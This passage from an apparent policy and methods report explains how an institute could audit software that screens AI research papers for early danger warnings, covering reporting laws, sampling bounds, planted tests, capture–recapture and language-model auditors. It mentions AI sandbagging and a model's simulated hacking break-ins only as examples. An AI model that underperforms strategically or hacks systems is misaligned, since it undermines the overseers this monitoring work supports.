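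From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice also give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself.

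The reports these laws require would probably have helped with only two of the five findings. The attack on HAWK and the new algorithms harmed nobody and involved no loss of control, so they would probably not count as incidents. A faster fall in pretraining loss is not an incident either. The break-ins took place on a simulated network, but the same hacking ability should appear in the risk assessments that California and the EU require for new models. Faster progress at Anthropic could have appeared in California's summaries of internal risks, if the company's assessment covered it. The reports would have gone to regulators first. California keeps incident reports and internal-risk summaries out of its public records, so an institute elsewhere would need an agreement with the state to see them.

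Incident reports are also a poor substitute for capability reports, because an incident usually comes after a warning would have been most useful. A law could instead start a deadline when a developer first has good evidence that a model has crossed a danger threshold, whether or not anyone has been harmed. If Anthropic's models had crossed its research threshold by July 15, a 15-day deadline would have required the company to tell a regulator by the end of July, more than three months before METR published. But Anthropic did not believe at the time that they had crossed it. To cover such a case, the law would also have to require developers to report estimates close to the threshold, with their range of uncertainty and the supporting data.

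## A worked audit of one year of AI papers

A monitor that covers all the right sources still misses any warnings its software rejects. To estimate how many it misses, an institute can have people label a random sample of the rejected papers, known as an audit sample. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) calculate how many labels such an audit needs, and the number is very large when warnings are rare.

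In this invented year, 120,000 papers enter the corpus. Software flags 6,000, and people read all of those and confirm 47 warnings. Nobody reads the other 114,000. For simplicity, we assume that the readers recognised every warning they saw. In a real audit, auditors would also have to sample the 5,953 papers that the readers dismissed, because the Redgrave team got its 100% by leaving out such papers.

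### Why labels on accepted papers are not enough

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the flagged papers alone cannot give an auditor a useful upper limit on the number of misses without an added assumption. Finding that warnings become scarce near the cut-off, for example, is not enough.

1. Imagine that none of the 114,000 rejected papers is a warning.
2. Now imagine that all of them are, while the 6,000 flagged papers and their labels stay the same.
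3. A method that uses only the flagged papers' labels has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same upper limit on the number of misses.
4. If the limit is to be right 95% of the time whatever the truth is, it has to be right 95% of the time in the second case. It must therefore be 114,000, which the auditor knew already.

The second case is absurd, and an auditor can rule it out by assuming that warnings become steadily rarer further down the ranking. Several of the stopping rules described earlier depend on a similar assumption. But the flagged papers cannot be used to test the assumption below the cut-off, and it is most likely to fail for a new kind of danger.

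### What a clean sample guarantees

Suppose the auditor reads $n$ random papers out of $N_0$ rejected ones and finds no warnings. With confidence $1-\delta$, the number of missed warnings $M$ then satisfies

$$M \le N_0\left(1 - \delta^{1/n}\right)$$

For 3,000 papers and 95% confidence, the limit is 113. The formula is slightly cautious because it allows for drawing the same paper twice. The exact hypergeometric calculation, the same test as in the 2020 stopping rule, gives 112. So the audit guarantees only that

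$$\text{recall} \ge \frac{47}{47 + 112} \approx 30\%$$

There may be no missed warnings at all, but 250 hours of reading cannot rule out 112 of them.

To plan an audit, turn the calculation round. Ruling out $m$ or more misses takes a clean sample of about

$$n = N_0\left(1 - \delta^{1/m}\right) \le \frac{N_0}{m}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The software found 47 warnings, so its recall is at least 90% only if it missed five or fewer. To rule out six or more misses, the auditor has to read about 44,800 papers. The table assumes that each paper takes five minutes to read and that the sample contains no warnings.

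| Rejected papers read | Hours | Misses still possible | Recall guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 250 | 112 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 830 | 32 | 59% |
| 25,200 | 2,100 | 11 | 81% |
| 44,800 | 3,730 | 5 | 90% |
| 72,000 | 6,000 | 2 | 96% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a good system can easily fail the audit. If the software missed five papers, its true recall would be 90%, but a sample of 44,800 would include at least one of the five 92% of the time. If it missed only one, the sample would include that paper about four times in ten. In the smaller audit, finding one warning among the 3,000 papers would raise the limit from 112 to about 178 and lower the guaranteed recall to 21%.

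A cleverer plan, such as choosing each paper in light of the labels so far, could not save much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show this by imagining $m$ warnings hidden at random among the rejected papers. An audit that reads $T$ of those papers comes across a hidden warning with a probability of at most $mT/N_0$. If it reads too few, it will usually see the same labels as if nothing were hidden, and will wrongly pass the system. The average number of rejected papers read, when the system has in fact missed nothing, must therefore be at least

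$$(1-\beta-\delta)\,\frac{N_0}{m}$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that the audit fails a system with no misses. With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both at 5% and $m = 6$, this is 17,100 papers. Some better plan might exist between 17,100 and 44,800, but any valid audit needs a number of labels proportional to $N_0/m$.

The same method works far better when relevant items are common. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor labels 300 of the rejected sentences and finds none relevant, so the software missed at most 853. The auditor also labels 500 flagged sentences and finds 100 relevant, so the flagged set contains at least 4,983 relevant sentences. With these 800 labels, the auditor can guarantee a recall of at least 85%. The 853 possible misses are only about a sixth of the relevant sentences flagged, whereas in the invented year 112 misses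 would be more than twice the 47 warnings.

The guarantee also requires the team to finalize the system before it looks at the audit labels. If the team adjusts the software to catch papers like one the auditor found it had missed, the old labels can't certify the new version, because the team used them to design it. This need not delay warnings. An institute could label about 58 rejected papers a week, which would take five hours, and pass on any warning the same day. If it then changed the software, it would treat papers that arrived afterwards as a separate pool with its own sample.

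### Sampling where misses are likely

A stratified sample takes more papers from the parts of the rejected pool that seem most likely to contain missed warnings. Suppose there are 20 missed warnings, 16 of them among the 14,000 papers just below the cut-off and four among the remaining 100,000. A simple random sample of 3,000 papers would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of the 20. Taking 2,000 papers from the upper group and 1,000 from the lower group would raise that chance to 92%. To estimate the total, the auditor would count each missed warning found in the upper group as seven and each one found in the lower group as 100.

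Stratifying is therefore a good way to discover that a system is missing papers, but it does not make a clean result more reassuring. If neither sample contained a warning, there could still be up to 23 misses in the upper group and 366 in the lower one (allowing a 2.5% risk of error for each), so the guaranteed recall would be only 11%. The auditor could instead assume that the lower group contains no warnings and use all 3,000 labels on the upper group. If that sample were clean, there could be at most 12 misses, and recall would be at least 80%. The audit that guaranteed 30% used the same number of labels, so the whole improvement comes from the assumption. The assumption might be reasonable for papers on hacking, if past audits had never found a warning ranked so low, but it would be a guess for a danger that the software does not recognise.

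Pinterest uses a smoother version to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from other software. A small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Each violation then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias. The system has run every day for over a year. An institute could do the same with its ranking scores, though one warning with a very low score would dominate the estimate, as single emails did in the 2009 TREC exercise.

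### Planting known warnings

An institute can also plant papers it already knows to be warnings among the incoming ones and count how many the screening finds. This takes little work, and it tests the readers as well as the software. By the formula used earlier for screening tests, finding all of 59 planted papers would show a recall of at least 95%, and reading them would take about five hours.

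That figure applies to real warnings only if the planted ones are a random sample of all warnings, including those the system would miss. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that relevant items found by reviewing the flagged pool don't meet this condition. If an institute planted the 47 papers it found last year, it would mostly be testing whether its software could find them again.

Suppose that 60% of warnings have clear abstracts and the software finds 98% of these. The other 40% mention the dangerous result only in passing, and the software finds 40% of those. True recall is

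$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.40 \approx 75\%$$

but a planted set made up of clear abstracts would give about 98%. Better planted cases are warnings that came to light in some other way, for example through a random audit, a colleague's tip or a later paper that cited them. Even those favour findings that somebody eventually noticed.

The auditor can make the test harder by adding altered copies of the papers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test in which the auditor chooses a fixed method of rewriting, such as paraphrasing, and counts an item as lost if the software rejects any version of it. For AI papers, the auditor could replace "sandbagging" with "strategic underperformance" and similar terms throughout. If the software accepted every version of 59 randomly drawn warnings, it would probably lose fewer than 5% of warnings to that kind of rewording. Ten versions of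 each paper would still count as 59 tests, not 590, because versions of one paper tend to pass or fail together. The result would also apply only to the kinds of rewording the auditor tested.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

Capture–recapture needs no extra reading if two detectors have already searched the same papers. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 estimate of how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and apply it to literature searches. Let detector A find $N_A$ warnings and detector B find $N_B$, with $N_{AB}$ in common. B has then found a share $N_{AB}/N_A$ of A's warnings. If B is equally good at finding all the others, this share is also B's recall, $N_B/N$, where $N$ is the total number of warnings. Therefore

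$$N \approx \frac{N_A N_B}{N_{AB}}$$

Suppose two detectors found the 47 warnings in the invented year. One found 40, the other found 35, and they had 28 in common. The estimated total is $40 \times 35 / 28 = 50$, so only three warnings seem to be missing and recall appears to be 94%.

Webster and Kemp derive a more careful estimate of the number missed by both:

$$\frac{(N_A - N_{AB} + 1)(N_B - N_{AB} + 1)}{N_{AB}} = \frac{13 \times 8}{28} \approx 3.7$$

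with a standard deviation of 2.7 in this case. They also apply it to a real medical review of just over 8,000 papers. Two searchers found 177 and 265 relevant papers, 171 of them the same, and the formula suggests that they had missed about four.

Now suppose there are 30 more warnings that neither detector can find, perhaps because both read only abstracts and these papers report the danger in an appendix. The 30 papers don't change any of the three counts, so the estimate is still 50. But the true total is 80, so recall is 47/80, or 59%. The standard deviation doesn't reflect this error, since 33 misses would be almost 11 standard deviations above the estimate of 3.7 misses.

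Webster and Kemp warn that two searchers can both overlook most of a hard-to-find group and so overestimate their recall. They still think a minimum number of misses is better than no estimate. That is fair, as long as the institute reports the 94% as a likely maximum for recall. The method can't guarantee a minimum recall, because it uses labels only from papers that at least one detector flagged, and the proof about accepted papers applies to it too.

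When Bron and colleagues relied on such an estimate instead of the upper end of its confidence interval, only 10% of runs reached 95% recall, and average recall was 84%.

Detectors that work in different ways are less likely to share a blind spot. For example, one could read abstracts while the other reads full texts or follows citations. But only a random sample is certain to be independent of the software's blind spots. In the example, reading 3,000 random rejects would find at least one of the 33 missed warnings about 59% of the time, and reading 10,000 would do so 95% of the time. Exposing a large hidden group therefore takes much less reading than guaranteeing 90% recall.

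### Language models as auditors

A language model can easily read 44,800 papers, which would be a huge job for people. At the price given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, labelling the abstracts of all 114,000 rejected papers would cost about $470. This would eliminate sampling error, but the model would mislabel some abstracts.

Let $r$ be the share of missed warnings that the model recognises and $f$ the share of irrelevant papers that it wrongly labels as warnings. If it labels $F$ rejected papers as warnings, a standard correction gives

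$$\hat{M} = \frac{F - fN_0}{r - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent formula for tests in which one model grades another. The formula works poorly when warnings are rare. Suppose 30 of the 114,000 rejected papers are warnings, $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 1%. The model labels 27 real warnings and about 1,140 irrelevant papers as warnings. With the right value of $f$, the formula estimates 30 warnings. If the auditor thinks $f$ is 0.9%, the estimate is 158, and at 1.1% it is about minus 98. To measure $f$ to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 irrelevant papers, nearly as many as in the audit the model was meant to replace.

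Dobi and colleagues had the same problem at Pinterest. They calculate that when 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. An institute can easily fix this by having people read all 1,167 papers that the model labelled as warnings. This would take under 100 hours and recover 27 of the 30 missed warnings. False alarms would then take up reading time but would not distort the estimate.

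The model's misses are harder to deal with. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if the labeller recognises at least a share $s$ of every kind of warning, dividing the limit by $s$ keeps an audit of random rejects valid. For the sample of 3,000 and $s = 0.8$, the limit rises from 113 to about 142, and the guaranteed recall falls from 30% to 25%. The same adjustment applies to human auditors, who also overlook warnings.

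The model has to recognise 80% of the warnings that the screening software missed. These are the hard ones, and if the same model did the screening, it has already rejected them once. When Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice on the same records, the second run found only about a quarter of the relevant papers that the first had missed. A different model may do better, but to show that it recognises 80% of missed warnings, the auditor would need to test it on at least 14 of them, and with only 14 it would have to recognise every one. If there were 30 missed warnings among the 114,000 rejects, people would have to read about 53,000 randomly chosen rejects to find 14.

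Recent work on language-model judges reaches similar conclusions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the correction needs human-checked examples representative of both correct and incorrect answers. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a corrected difference between two sets of model answers had an interval from −0.146 to +0.197, too wide to tell which set scored higher. More human labels would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have assumed that the labelled examples resembled the rest.

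The correction fails if the automated check reports nothing, because no formula can estimate the number of missed cases from a count of zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. The language model that graded the conversations had often described such defects in its notes, but the gate did not use its grades or notes. An audit should therefore test every step, up to the point where a warning reaches someone who can act on it.

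A language model is thus useful in an audit as an extra detector, with people checking what it flags. It can also sort the random sample so that people see the likely warnings first. But if the institute wants to quote a guaranteed recall, people have to label the whole sample.

### When several papers report the same danger

An institute needs to learn of each danger, and it may not need every paper about it. If three separate papers report a danger and the system finds each with probability 0.6, the chance that it finds at least one is

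$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^3 = 0.936$$

or about 94%. By the same reasoning, a system needs 95% recall to catch 95% of the dangers that only one paper reports, but 78% is enough when there are two papers and 63% when there are three.

METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss, for example, would probably have alerted a screener that had passed over OpenAI's own page.

The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, and papers on one danger often share terms, methods or even authors. Suppose the system finds 90% of papers on familiar dangers and 30% of papers on unfamiliar ones, and half of all dangers are of each kind. Average recall is still 60%, but the chance of finding at least one of three papers is now

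$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.1^3\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.7^3\right) \approx 0.83$$

Almost all the dangers that it misses are unfamiliar.

Waiting for another paper also takes time. If the three independent papers appear a month apart, the chance of having noticed the danger is 60% after the first, 84% after the second and 94% after the third. An institute that relies on repeated reports will therefore learn of a danger at least a month late 40% of the time. Some of the most important findings may have only one source, such as an evaluator with access to a company's internal data.

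The institute also can't strengthen the audit's guarantee by assuming that other papers report the same dangers as the ones it misses. The 112 possible misses might all concern dangers the institute already knows about, or each might be the only paper on a different danger. To tell how many dangers it is missing, the institute would have to record, for each miss it finds in the audit, whether another paper on the same danger had already reached a reader.

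### Dividing the work

One full-time reader has about 2,080 hours a year. In the invented year, that would be enough for a useful audit but not for a guarantee of 90%.

| Task | Papers | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the papers that the software flags | 6,000 | 500 |
| Check what a second model picks out of the rejects | about 1,170 | 100 |
| Label random rejects | 10,000 | 830 |
| Define relevance, settle disputes and judge new dangers | | 650 |

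An institute needs to read the 10,000 random rejects to discover kinds of danger that its software ranks near the bottom, and to give a credible recall figure. But reading them turns up few warnings. With 20 misses placed as in the stratified example, they would contain about two, while the 10,000 papers just below the cut-off would contain at least 11 if the ranking were any better than random within that group. An institute that only wanted more warnings this year would read those instead. If it has to save time, it could label 3,000 random rejects and spend the other 580 hours further down the ranking.

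People must define relevance first, because both the software and the auditors apply the definition. They have to decide, for example, whether a model's success counts as a warning if the test had no active defenders, and revise such decisions as AI improves. The definition should also leave room for dangers that nobody has listed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the ordering agent's grading scheme had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of 114 notes in which the model described faults in order confirmation or in the contents of the cart, 113 came with a bad grade for brand voice. A screening form that listed only hacking, pathogens and deception could hide a new danger in the same way. The form needs a category for results that seem dangerous but fit none of the others, and a person should read every paper placed in it.

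Disputes over labels need people too, including the second reader who checks each miss the audit finds. For borderline cases, Pinterest's practice is a reasonable example to follow. Before measuring a new type of violation, Pinterest compares the language model's labels with the majority view of three human labellers, and subject experts settle the cases that affect the result most.

Software can take over the routine rejection of papers, one kind of danger at a time. It should first be tested on known warnings of that kind that the team neither found with it nor used to tune it, and its recall should be at least as high as that of the institute's own readers. The number of misses that the random audit leaves possible should also be below a limit the institute set in advance. The institute has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the definition of a warning. When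 a danger has only two or three known examples, this test is impossible, so people should read everything that a deliberately broad search returns.
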